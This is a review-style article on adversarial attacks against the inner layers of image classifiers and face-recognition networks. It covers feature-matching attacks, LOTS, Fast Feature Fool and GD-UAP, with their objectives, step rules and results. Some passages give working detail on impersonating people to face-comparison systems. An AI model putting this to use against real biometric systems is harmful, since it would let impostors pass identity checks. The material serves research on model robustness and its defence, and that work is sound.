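# Adversarial attacks on the intermediate activations of neural networks, and what they show about internal representations

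## What it means to attack a network's intermediate activations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person still takes it for an ordinary input. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, gives a similar definition. The best-known examples are photographs. Each pixel changes by a few brightness levels, and an image classifier, a network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, changes its answer. Most methods for making such images use objectives that depend only on the network's output, as *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) observes. This output is either the class scores from the last layer or the probabilities computed from them.

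A smaller family of methods, which began in 2015, targets the layers between input and output. The attacker changes an image until the activations in these layers match those of a different image, grow very large, or move far from their original values. One practical reason to study these attacks is that other systems reuse the same layers. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* that systems for locating or outlining objects are built on networks trained to classify images, so disrupting a shared layer can cause errors in tasks the attacker never considered. The attacks are also a way to study the network. If two photographs that look nothing alike can produce nearly the same activations at some layer, that limits what anyone can claim the layer represents.

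### Layers, activations and representations

A network receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of them. The network passes the list through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple function to it, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation for that image. Training sets the weights, and the attacks described here do not change them.

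The representation of an image x at a given layer is the vector of all that layer's activations for x. It is written φ(x), or φₖ(x) when the layer k matters. In a classifier, the last step, called the readout, turns the final representation into one score per class. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. Other networks, called encoders, don't produce class scores. Instead, another system uses their final representation, called the embedding, in place of the image.

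In general, φ cannot be inverted. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, explain that a representation that stays the same under changes of viewpoint or lighting has discarded that information, so many different images share it. They study what is lost through feature inversion, which starts with only a representation and searches for an image whose own representation is close to it, using added penalties to favour natural-looking images. Anything recognisable in the reconstruction was probably still in the representation, though the penalties can add some detail. Researchers later ran the same search on attacked images to see which picture the inner layers still represented.

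### Gradient steps on the pixels

An attacker first sets a perturbation budget ε, the most that any pixel value may change, so the altered image x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) mostly uses budgets of 16 or less on the 0–255 scale, because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Budgets of 8, 10 and 16 are common throughout this literature. Papers that scale pixel values from 0 to 1 write 16 as roughly 0.06.

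The tool for choosing which way to move each pixel comes from training. A loss J(x, y) measures how badly the network does on image x with true class y; for classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. Training computes the gradient of J with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to bring J down. An attacker holds the weights still, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to drive J up. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, does this in one step:

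x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The method changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. It is fast, but at the expense of quality, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) cautions against treating its output as the smallest perturbation that would work.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that invisible changes can have a large effect because they add up across many inputs. Suppose a unit has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the weighted sum by εmn. If the signs of the changes were random and the weights equal in size, most of the changes would cancel, and the sum would typically move by only about εm√n. For 150,528 inputs, the coordinated version is about 388 times stronger. The same argument holds for any weighted sum, including those that feed units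 in the middle of a network, so the same small budgets make internal attacks possible.

Real networks are not linear over the whole range that ε allows, so a direction that raises the loss at first may stop doing so partway. Kurakin and colleagues therefore introduced an iterated form of FGSM that takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. After every step, it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the legal range. With ε = 8, a pixel that started at 120 must end between 112 and 128, and one that started at 250 must end between 242 and 255. Their steps changed each pixel by 1, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten when ε = 8, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of its permitted range.

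Gradient steps can also help defend a network. In adversarial training, the network learns from perturbed inputs as well as clean ones. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, and they regenerated the perturbed images as the weights changed. Small perturbations affect an adversarially trained network less. Such networks are useful here mainly for comparison, because a weakness that disappears under adversarial training is partly caused by ordinary training.

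### One objective at the output, three inside

To attack an inner layer, an attacker can keep the loop and replace the loss. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) is a direct instance: it measures the Euclidean distance between two representations at a chosen layer and uses the gradient of that distance to move the pixels. With ‖·‖ for ordinary Euclidean length, and the same pixel budget throughout, the objectives are:

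- Output attack: make J(x′, y) as large as possible.
- Feature-matching attack: make ‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖ as small as possible, where g is some other image.
- Activation-inflating attack: make ‖φₖ(x′)‖ as large as possible at many layers k at once.
- Feature-disrupting attack: make ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ as large as possible.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) introduced the matching objective in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They call x the source image and g the guide image. They call the result a feature adversary to distinguish it from the "label adversaries" of earlier work.

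*Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) introduced inflation as a way to find a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network on most images. It measured each layer by its mean activation. Its sequel, *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018), used the Euclidean length given in the list above. Both papers multiply the layers' values together instead of adding them, so a small value at any one layer shrinks the whole product.

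To disrupt a representation, Naseer and colleagues push it away from the clean one at a single layer. Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, sum the distance over many layers and also keep the ordinary loss. At the first step x′ equals x, so the distance is zero and its gradient gives no direction to follow. Naseer and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to the image before they start.

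In their pure form, the three internal objectives don't use the true class y, so an attacker can apply them to an encoder that has no classes. Any change in the predicted label is therefore a by-product.

### An example with two activations

The label depends only loosely on these objectives, which is easiest to see in a network whose last representation has only two activations, h₁ and h₂. The score is h₁ − h₂. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B, so the boundary is the line h₁ = h₂. The source image has representation (3, 1) and the guide has (0, 4).

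| Vector added to (3, 1) | New representation | Distance moved | Norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 1) | 0 | 3.16 | 2 |
| (−1, +1), to the boundary | (2, 2) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 0 |
| (−3, +3), to the guide | (0, 4) | 4.24 | 4.00 | −4 |
| (+4, +4), even inflation | (7, 5) | 5.66 | 8.60 | 2 |
| (+2, +5), uneven inflation | (5, 6) | 5.39 | 7.81 | −1 |

An output attack succeeds as soon as the representation crosses the decision boundary. At (1.9, 2.1) the label is already B, but the point is 1.56 from the source and 2.69 from the guide. The altered image therefore still resembles its source more at this layer, although someone who looked only at the label would conclude that the network had confused the two images. Matching the guide requires moving the representation three times as far as reaching the boundary does. This also changes the label, because the guide is well inside class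 B.

Inflating the activations changes the label to class B only if h₂ grows by more than 2 beyond whatever h₁ gains. Adding 4 to both activations almost triples the norm but leaves the score unchanged, because the readout subtracts one activation from the other. Adding (2, 5) is a shorter move and produces a smaller norm, but it flips the label. Doubling the representation to (6, 2) is also uneven growth, but it favours h₁, so it raises the score to 4 and makes the original label firmer.

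The same arithmetic applies to disruption. The point (7, 5) is farther from the source than the guide is, so the disrupting objective scores it higher than a perfect match with the guide, yet the image keeps its label. A paper that measures only how far activations move has not shown that the network misclassifies, or the reverse. In deep networks, large movement and misclassification tend to occur together more than they do in this example, because further layers usually lie between the attacked layer and the readout. Each has its own weights and ReLUs, so growth that is even at one layer may be uneven at the next. Mopuri, Garg and Babu rely on this. Their perturbation is meant to mislead each layer's units in turn, until the accumulated disturbance makes the network misclassify.

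### Changing the pixels or changing the activations

The table moved the representation directly, as if an attacker could write into the layer. Some papers do exactly that, and the phrase "representation attack" covers both their method and attacks on the image. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, separate the two formally. They write the network as a representation followed by a linear readout with weights w, so that its output is w · φ(x); in the example, w = (1, −1). A perturbation δ can then enter in either of two places:

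w · φ(x + δ)  or  w · (φ(x) + δ)

In the first expression, δ is a change to the pixels, and the network computes a new representation from the altered image. All the attacks listed above work this way, whether the attacker scores the result at the output or at an inner layer. In the second expression, the image is unchanged and the attacker adds δ directly to the layer's activations, which is called an activation-space perturbation. This changes the output by w · δ, whatever the image. Adding (−1.1, 1.1) lowers every input's score by 2.2, so it flips the classification of every class A image that scored below 2.2.

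Changing pixels gives an attacker less direct control over the activations. Suppose the toy image has two pixel values, p and q. Raising p by 1 adds 0.3 to h₁ and 0.2 to h₂, while raising q by 1 adds 0.1 to h₁ and 0.2 to h₂. If the attacker keeps the largest change to either pixel as small as possible, bringing the score from 2 down to 0 requires lowering p by 10 and raising q by 10. This moves the representation to (1, 1) rather than (2, 2), the nearest point on the boundary. If each pixel can change by at most 8, the attack fails because the score can only fall to 0.4. Matching the guide requires lowering p by 22.5 and raising q by 37.5, far beyond any usual limit. If the attacker instead tries to inflate the activations by raising both pixels by 8, the norm more than doubles to 7.49 and the score stays at 2. Each of these outcomes depends on how the earlier layers turn pixels into activations,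 whereas an activation-space perturbation bypasses those layers.

Adding a perturbation δ to the activations φ(x) can also produce vectors that no image produces. For instance, a ReLU layer never outputs a negative number, but φ(x) + δ can contain one. A successful attack on the activations therefore shows how the later layers respond to a vector, but not whether any image could produce that vector.

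The size of a perturbation also means something different for activations than for pixels. Limiting the size of a pixel perturbation roughly limits how visible it is. At inner layers, however, a perturbation can grow a great deal with no visible change in the image, as Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) note in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*. Activations also have no fixed scale. When Goodfellow and colleagues considered adding perturbations to hidden layers during training, they found that activations in networks with unbounded units became very large, making the perturbations relatively small.

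The terms used in the papers do not always match this division. Gupta and colleagues call changes to the activations "representation-space attacks" and changes to the input "data-space attacks". By that definition, Sabour and colleagues used a data-space attack to produce their feature adversaries, although their paper's title refers to manipulating representations. Gupta and colleagues also apply their own definition loosely to vision-language models, which feed the output of an image encoder into a language model. They treat text as such a model's data and an image as closer to a perturbation of its activations, so they classify an attack that changes only pixels as a representation-space attack.

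The distinction matters most for transfer, when an attack computed on one model also succeeds on another. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose weights are available, and tries it on a victim model. Kurakin and colleagues credit Szegedy and co-workers with showing in 2014 that an image built to fool one classifier often fools another. Pixel attacks are simple to test this way because any model that accepts images will accept the altered one. To transfer an activation-space perturbation, the attacker must add the same vector to a layer of the victim. That layer must have the same number of units as the surrogate's, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that units in the same position respond to the same things in both models.

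## 2015–2016: Making one image look like another inside the network

Before neural networks became standard in image recognition, most systems described photographs with hand-designed features. Two popular kinds, SIFT and HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), summarise the directions of edges in small patches of an image. In *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*, Tatu, Lauze and colleagues (2011) asked how many different images share one HOG description. They altered a photograph so that its HOG features matched those of a different photograph, while it still looked like the original. This worked when the patches barely overlapped, and worked less well as the overlap grew. Mahendran and Vedaldi made the broader claim that suitable noise can give any two images nearly identical SIFT features. Their own feature inversions showed that such features keep much of the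 image, which seems to contradict this claim. They explain that the match depends on noise that natural images are very unlikely to contain.

In November 2015, Sabour and colleagues posted the first version of their paper, which showed that an attacker can do the same to a deep network, which learns its features from data. Earlier attacks had changed the label a network gave an image. Sabour and colleagues did not find this very surprising, because the region of representation space that belongs to one class is large and perhaps unbounded, so a small change may move an image into another class's region. They set the harder goal of bringing the altered image's representation close to that of one particular photograph, which could show something entirely unrelated.

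### The optimisation problem

For a chosen layer k, the matching objective and its pixel limit are:

minimise ‖φₖ(x′) − φₖ(g)‖²  subject to  ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε

Sabour and colleagues set the limit ε to 10 out of 255 for most experiments. They did not tune it for each image, and raised it only for layers near the input. Larger limits made the noise visible, but the team found no natural image in which the noise revealed the guide image.

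They solved the problem with L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser. Plain gradient steps use only the slope at the current point. L-BFGS-B also uses an estimate of how the slope is changing, which it computes by comparing the gradients from recent steps. It lets the user set a lower and an upper limit for every variable (the final B stands for "bounds"), so the search stays within the pixel budget and the attacker doesn't need to clip the image afterwards.

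Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. A unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the previous layer, and a unit in a fully connected layer takes it from the whole of that layer. CaffeNet's input consists of 154,587 numbers. Sabour and colleagues attacked these layers:

- C2, the second convolutional layer, with 186,624 activations.
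- Norm2, a pooled and rescaled version of C2's output, with 43,264.
- C3, the third convolutional layer, with 64,896.
- P5, the pooled output of the fifth convolutional layer, with 9,216.
- FC7, the last layer before the class scores, with 4,096.

### How close the altered images came

Although the objective doesn't include labels, the predicted labels changed almost every time. Sabour and colleagues drew 100 random source–guide pairs from ImageNet and altered each source to match its guide at FC7, with a perturbation limit of 10. CaffeNet never gave an altered image the source's class, and it gave the guide's class in 95% of cases. The altered images took the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases when the experiment was repeated on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG CNN-S and two versions of AlexNet whose training data included photographs of places.

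The main measure of success was a ratio of distances at the attacked layer:

r = ‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖ / ‖φ(x) − φ(g)‖

A ratio of 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect match. Below 0.5, the triangle inequality guarantees that the altered image is closer to the guide than to its source. At FC7, the average ratio was 0.32 with a budget of 5, 0.12 with a budget of 10 and 0.05 with a budget of 25. An image with a ratio of 0.12 is at least seven times as far from its source as from its guide. In a larger set of more than 20,000 pairs, only 0.1% still had a ratio of 0.8 or above, even with a budget of 5.

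Early layers were harder to match. At C2 the average ratio was 0.66 with a budget of 10, and reaching 0.50 took a budget of 20. An image with a ratio of 0.66 has moved considerably towards the guide but may still be closer to its source.

At FC7, the altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour, and it was much closer to the guide than images of the guide's class usually are to their own nearest neighbours. Only 8% of the altered images were closer to their source than two images of the source's class are to each other on average, so by this layer's distances, most altered photographs of a car would no longer belong with photographs of cars.

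Sabour and colleagues also compared neighbours, because the same distance can be large in a crowded part of the space and small in a sparse one. For 100 pairs per network, they found the three training images nearest to the guide and the three nearest to the altered image, excluding the guide. In CaffeNet, the two sets were identical for 71% of pairs and shared at least two images for 95%. In the other five networks, the sets were identical for 72% to 91% of pairs and shared at least two images for 97% to 100%. They then ranked each point within its class by its average distance to its three nearest neighbours. The altered image and the guide typically differed in rank by about 1 to 6 percentile points, depending on the network, although the largest difference in CaffeNet was 65 points.

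The altered image matches the guide in only part of the network. Sabour and colleagues used feature inversion to reconstruct the image from its activations at several layers. Reconstructions from the lower layers looked more like the source, and those from the higher layers looked like the guide. The change usually began at the targeted layer. When the attack targeted C3, the reconstruction from that layer mixed the two pictures, in line with the weaker matches at early layers.

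The match also does not carry over well to other networks. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images made using one network, but they usually did not choose the guide's class. Part of that 54% may be ordinary error, since these networks also misclassify some unaltered photographs. Researchers later used matched images to test how similar two networks are.

### Whether the matched representations look natural

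A representation can be close to that of a photograph and still combine activations in a way that no photograph does. Sabour and colleagues ran two tests for this at FC7 and P5. In both, they used 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours as a reference set. They then scored the altered image against the other five and against more distant neighbours, ranked 41st to 50th.

The first test used probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), which fits a Gaussian distribution to the reference set. The distribution is wide in directions where the neighbours differ and narrow in all others. Sabour and colleagues centred it on the guide and calculated how much less likely the altered image was than the guide. An image that differed from the guide in a direction where natural images hardly vary would get a very low likelihood.

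The second test, angular consistency, does not assume any particular shape for the neighbourhood. For a point z, the guide g and reference points x₁ to xₖ, the score is the average cosine of the angle between two directions, from z to each reference point and from g to the same reference point:

Ω(z, g) = (1/k) Σᵢ cos∠(xᵢ − z, xᵢ − g)

The reference points surround the guide, so they lie in many directions from it. From a point far outside the neighbourhood, they all lie in roughly the same direction, so the two sets of directions differ. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when z is at the same position as g.

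The altered images looked like members of the neighbourhood by both tests. The results were similar whether the guides came from the training or the validation images, so the effect does not depend on the network having memorised the guide. But both scores rise automatically as a point approaches the guide, and the attack is designed to bring the altered image close to it, so the tests partly measure that small distance again.

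Sabour and colleagues also compared feature adversaries with label-based adversarial images, which they made using Szegedy and co-workers' method of searching for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. The label-based images changed class but did not lie among natural images. The Gaussian around their nearest neighbour described them poorly, and the spacing around the adversarial image was only weakly related to the spacing around that neighbour, whereas the two were correlated for feature adversaries. A label attack can stop just across the class boundary, in a region that ordinary photographs do not occupy.

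The two kinds of image also activate different units. In a ReLU network many activations are exactly zero for any given image. Sabour and colleagues counted the units that were active for the source, the altered image or both, and calculated the share that were active for both:

| Layer | Feature adversary | Label-based adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 78% | 94% |
| C3 | 60% | 85% |
| C5 | 33% | 70% |
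| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

In the convolutional layers, the share of active units changed by no more than about two percentage points, so the feature attack must have switched off many of the source's units and switched on a similar number of others. Some of the gap between the columns may come from the size of the perturbations. The label method keeps its perturbation as small as possible, while the feature attack can use the full size allowed, and the columns already differ at C1, the layer closest to the pixels.

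Feature adversaries look less natural when several layers are examined together. In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) used the same attack on a face-recognition network. They recorded the representation after each of the network's 16 blocks, measured its distance from a typical example of each of 500 people, and gave all 8,000 distances to a small detector network. They had trained the detector only on output attacks, but it still separated targeted feature adversaries from clean images with a score of up to 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This is probably because a feature adversary resembles one person in the early blocks and another in the late ones, which few real photographs do. When the attacker accepted any wrong identity, the best score fell to 0.70, because these attacks stop as soon as the identity changes and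 so leave less for the detector to find.

### Linearity, random weights and failures

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained label-based adversarial examples by networks being too close to linear. Sabour and colleagues tested whether this also explains feature adversaries. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image:

φ(x′) ≈ φ(x) + J(x′ − x)

Here J is the matrix of slopes, one for every combination of pixel value and activation. They solved the matching problem for this approximation under the same pixel limit, and the resulting images stayed at 80% or more of their original distance from the guide. With a large enough pixel limit, the full attack reduced that distance to 50% or less at every layer they tested from C2 upwards.

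ReLUs help to explain the gap. A unit that is off for the source has a slope of zero, so in the linear approximation it stays off however the pixels change. Yet a feature adversary shares only 12% of its active FC7 units with the source, so a close match requires switching on many units that the approximation leaves off. The result does not rule out linearity on a smaller scale, since the successful attack also follows slopes but recalculates them as the image changes.

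Next, Sabour and colleagues asked whether the attack needs a trained network at all. They filled CaffeNet with random weights from the distribution that training normally starts from. In a second version they adjusted these weights to be orthonormal, which keeps a layer from stretching some directions more than others. With a budget of 10, the average distance ratios were:

| Layer | Trained weights | Orthonormal random weights | Ordinary random weights |
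|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Norm2 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| FC7 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

At FC7, the orthonormal network was as easy to attack as the trained one. Ordinary random weights made the attack harder, but when the budget was raised to 25, the three networks had similar ratios (0.05, 0.05 and 0.04).

This weakens any claim that the attack exposes a flaw in what the network has learned. A random network has learned nothing, so if an attacker can make two images' activations match in it just as easily, the match alone is not evidence that training produced bad features. Sabour and colleagues concluded that feature adversaries may be a property of the architecture. The HOG result is consistent with this, because those features were not learned either.

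One possible reason is that FC7 reduces 154,587 input numbers to 4,096 activations, which leaves the attacker a lot of freedom. Layer size does not explain everything, though. In the trained network, C2 and Norm2 have the same ratio even though C2 has more than four times as many activations, and C3 is easier to match than Norm2 despite being larger.

Still, the random-weight experiment reproduces only part of the original result. The ratio is relative to the starting distance between source and guide, and a random network might place all photographs close together, in which case a ratio of 0.12 would describe a rather small movement. The experiment also measured only distances. In the trained network, an image moved close to the guide is also close to other images of the guide's class and is given that class's label, whereas a random network has no learned classes. The architecture may explain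 why representations are so easy to move, but training determines which positions correspond to which label.

Training can also make the attack fail. Sabour and colleagues tried it on a CaffeNet that had been trained further on Flickr photographs to recognise visual style. Matching the class scores was easy, but at FC7 the search often stopped far from the guide image. They suspected that the extra training had distorted the representation, so that Euclidean distance at FC7 was no longer useful for the search. That can't be the full explanation, because the attack works on a random network, which doesn't represent natural images well either.

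The other failures involved small images and hand-drawn characters. The attack succeeded on LeNet, a small early network, for some handwritten digits and low-resolution photographs. In other cases, Sabour and colleagues had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. They suggested the depth of the network, the area of the image that influences each unit and the type of image as possible causes, but did not determine which were responsible.

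### LOTS and systems that compare faces

A face-recognition system often has to recognise people who were not in its training data, so it can't have a class for each of them. Engineers therefore remove the classification layer and use the activations before it as a description of the face. They average the descriptions from several photographs of a person into a template. The system accepts a new photograph as that person if its description is close enough to the template. A feature-matching attack directly targets the activations used in this comparison.

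Andras Rozsa, Manuel Günther and Terrance Boult designed LOTS, short for layerwise origin-target synthesis, for such systems. In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* they object that L-BFGS takes too much computation, which limits the use of Sabour and colleagues' method. LOTS takes simple gradient steps towards a target representation t, which can be the representation of a real image, an average of several or any other vector:

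1. Calculate the gradient of ½‖t − φ(x′)‖² with respect to the pixels.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, so that the biggest change to any pixel value is 1.
3. Subtract the result from the image and clip every pixel value to the range 0–255.
4. Round a copy of the image to whole brightness levels and check whether the system accepts the copy as the target. If it doesn't, continue from the unrounded version.

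Suppose the gradient at three pixels is 0.02, −0.01 and 0.004. LOTS lowers the first by 1, raises the second by 0.5 and lowers the third by 0.2, while the fast gradient sign method with a step of 1 would move all three by 1. LOTS keeps the proportions of the gradient, so it makes smaller changes to pixels that have less effect. Keeping the unrounded image between steps lets small changes add up. If the third pixel goes down by 0.2 at every step, its rounded value changes after three steps.

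LOTS sets no limit on how much the image can change. It stops when the system accepts the image, and Rozsa, Günther and Boult counted an attempt as a failure after 500 steps because longer runs left highly visible noise. They measured visibility afterwards with PASS, a score from *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016). PASS aligns the original and altered images to discount tiny shifts, then compares their structure. A score of 1 means they look identical.

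The target network was VGG Face, trained on photographs of 2,622 people. Twelve people played the attacker, each represented by a single photograph: six from VGG Face's own dataset and six from outside it. Each tried to impersonate every person in the dataset (apart from themselves, for the first six). Rozsa, Günther and Boult compared two ways of attacking the full classifier with attacks on two systems that measure the distance between descriptions from FC7. They set the distance thresholds so that each system would wrongly accept one in 1,000 comparisons between different people. The table gives the results for the six outsiders, with the PASS scores averaged over all six:

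| System and target | Success | Average PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, aiming at the final probabilities | 98.4% | 0.983 |
| Classifier, aiming at the FC7 template | 98.3% | 0.987 |
| Euclidean distance between FC7 descriptions | 100% | 0.990 |
| Cosine distance between FC7 descriptions | 100% | 0.992 |

Attackers whose faces were in the training dataset had no clear advantage over outsiders. On the classifier, each attacker failed to impersonate 41 to 45 people, mostly the same ones each time. Rozsa, Günther and Boult suspect that the network recognises these people poorly regardless of the attack. Even on the classifier, aiming at FC7 generally produced less visible noise than aiming at the final probabilities.

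They conclude that systems based on deep features are easier to attack than the full classifier. The difference is consistent, but success also means something different for each kind of system. To fool the classifier, an image must score higher for the target than for all 2,621 other people, while to fool a distance system it only has to fall within a threshold of one template. At a false-accept rate of one in 1,000, an ordinary photograph falls within the threshold of two or three wrong people's templates on average. A successful LOTS image may therefore be much further from its target than one of Sabour and colleagues' images is from its guide.

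Massoli and colleagues compared output and feature attacks more directly, on a system that compares faces. Their feature attack, which used L-BFGS-B and budgets of 5 to 10, made a face recogniser assign a chosen wrong identity in about 96% of attempts. They then tested whether the altered photographs would also pass as other photographs of the chosen person. With a budget of 5, the share of pairs that passed rose from 4.0% to 92.8%. When the attacker accepted any wrong identity, the share rose from 19.9% to 81.5%, but an output attack by Carlini and Wagner raised it only from 8.0% to 9.3%. The targeted version of that output attack lowered the share from 50.5% to 34.9%, though 50.5% is a strangely high starting point for pairs of different people. Making the classifier give a wrong label therefore does little to help an impostor when the system compares representations.

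*JMA* (2024) notes that LOTS aims at the representation of an arbitrary example from the desired class, which may be farther away than necessary. *JMA* instead calculates which target representation the attacker can reach with the smallest change to the input.

Günther has since adapted LOTS to find which pixels influence an activation. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) uses the original step size and 500 iterations, but aims to reduce the activations at one position in a convolutional layer to zero. The pixels that change most are the ones those activations depend on. In a shallow face-recognition network, each position depended roughly on the part of the image directly beneath it, as popular methods for explaining a classifier's decisions assume. In deeper networks, much of the information at positions along the top of the layer came from the middle of the face.

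## From 2017: Universal perturbations that inflate activations

A feature-matching attack has to start afresh for every photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that an attacker can instead compute a single pattern that changes the label of most images it is added to. Their method is an output attack. It starts with a blank pattern v and goes through a set of training images one at a time:

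1. Add v to the image. If the label changes, go on to the next image.
2. If the label stays the same, find the smallest further change that pushes the image over its nearest class boundary, and add that change to v.
3. Clip v so that no pixel value moves by more than 10 out of 255.

The method cycles through the set until enough images change label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet images, about ten per class, and tested the patterns on 50,000 others. The fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes, was 78.3% for VGG-16 and 84.0% for ResNet-152. Random noise within the same limit changed only about 9% of labels in either network.

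Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain this success by the geometry of the class boundaries. The smallest change that takes an image over a boundary is perpendicular to that boundary. When they collected these directions for many images in CaffeNet, most lay in a small part of the space of possible changes. A random pattern built from only 100 directions fooled 38% of new images, while ordinary random noise of the same length fooled 10%. The boundaries near unrelated photographs therefore face in similar directions, and a pattern that crosses one will often cross others. The network also assigned the altered images to a few "dominant" classes, which they suspect occupy large regions of image space.

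This explanation covers the network's outputs but not what happens in earlier layers. The method also needs many images to work well. With 500 images, its fooling rate on GoogLeNet was just over 30%, compared with 78.9% with the full set.

### Fast Feature Fool

Mopuri and colleagues did without both the images and the class boundaries in *Fast Feature Fool*. They feed the pattern δ to the network by itself, with no photograph underneath, and adjust it to raise the mean activation l̄ᵢ(δ) at every convolutional layer i:

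minimise −log ∏ᵢ l̄ᵢ(δ)  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ < 10

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the direction in which the attack moves the pixels is:

∇ log ∏ᵢ l̄ᵢ = ∇ Σᵢ log l̄ᵢ = Σᵢ (∇l̄ᵢ / l̄ᵢ)

Each layer's gradient is divided by the layer's own mean activation, so the attack favors proportional growth. Suppose an early layer has a mean activation of 50 and a deep layer has one of 0.5. In a plain sum, raising the early layer's mean by 1% would count as much as doubling the deep layer's, since both add 0.5. The attack would then optimize the early layer almost exclusively. A step that raised the early layer's mean to 51 and halved the deep layer's to 0.25 would even increase the sum, although it would cut the product from 25 to 12.75.

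Dividing by the mean also removes the effect of a layer's arbitrary scale. If someone doubles all the activations of a ReLU layer and halves the weights applied to them, the network's outputs stay the same. This change would double the layer's influence on a plain sum, but it would only add a constant to the sum of logarithms, so the attack would proceed as before. Mopuri and colleagues give a simpler reason for preferring the product: it forces the activations at all layers to rise. That is slightly too strong, because the product also grows when one layer's activations double and another's fall by a third.

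The optimisation took about two minutes for GoogLeNet, compared with nearly four hours for the boundary method with 10,000 images. The resulting patterns fooled the two shallowest networks, CaffeNet and VGG-F, on about 81% of images. They fooled the deeper networks less often (56.4% for GoogLeNet, 47.1% for VGG-16 and 43.6% for VGG-19). When Mopuri and colleagues tested each pattern on the four networks it was not made for, it fooled them 41.3% of the time on average.

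### GD-UAP: a longer measure, more room and a realistic background

In their follow-up paper, Mopuri and colleagues call the improved method GD-UAP, for generalizable data-free universal adversarial perturbation. It replaces each layer's mean activation with the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm. The gradient of the norm pushes each unit in proportion to its current activation, whereas the gradient of the mean pushes all active units equally. In otherwise identical runs that used real images, the change raised the fooling rate from 72.68% to 77.77% for VGG-16 and from 65.43% to 66.68% for ResNet-152.

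GD-UAP also deals with saturation. The steps are large, so many pixels of the pattern soon reach the limit of +10 or −10, where clipping cancels any further increase in magnitude. *Fast Feature Fool* halved every pixel value each 300 steps, regardless of how many pixels were at the limit. GD-UAP tracks the share of pixels at the limit and halves the values only when that share has almost stopped growing. Halving preserves the pattern's shape, and later steps can then strengthen the parts that still help.

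A larger problem is that the pattern never meets a picture while the attack is shaping it. On its own, it gives the network inputs between −10 and 10, but in use it is a faint addition to an image with values from 0 to 255. Mopuri and colleagues offer two remedies:

- The range prior places random noise under the pattern. The noise has the same mean as the training images, and 99.9% of its values lie between 0 and 255. The attack then maximises the activations for noise plus pattern.
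- The data prior uses real training images in place of the noise. The attack still ignores their labels and only inflates activations.

The resulting fooling rates, with the boundary method's for comparison, are:

| Network | Random noise | GD-UAP, no prior | Range prior | Data prior | Boundary method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 84.88% | 87.02% | 91.54% | 93.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.29% | 58.62% | 71.44% | 83.54% | 78.9% |
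| VGG-16 | 8.62% | 45.47% | 63.08% | 77.77% | 78.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.99% | 29.78% | 37.3% | 66.68% | 84.0% |

Without a prior, GD-UAP does slightly worse on VGG-16 than *Fast Feature Fool* did, so the norm and the adaptive halving did not help there. The range prior adds 17.6 points, although the noise contains nothing to recognise. It probably helps mainly by activating a more realistic set of ReLUs, so that the attack learns which pixel changes matter when the network is already processing a full-strength input. The boundary method gains almost nothing from the same noise. Its pattern for GoogLeNet fooled only 10.56% of images, about the same as random noise, because the method learned to cross boundaries near inputs that look nothing like photographs.

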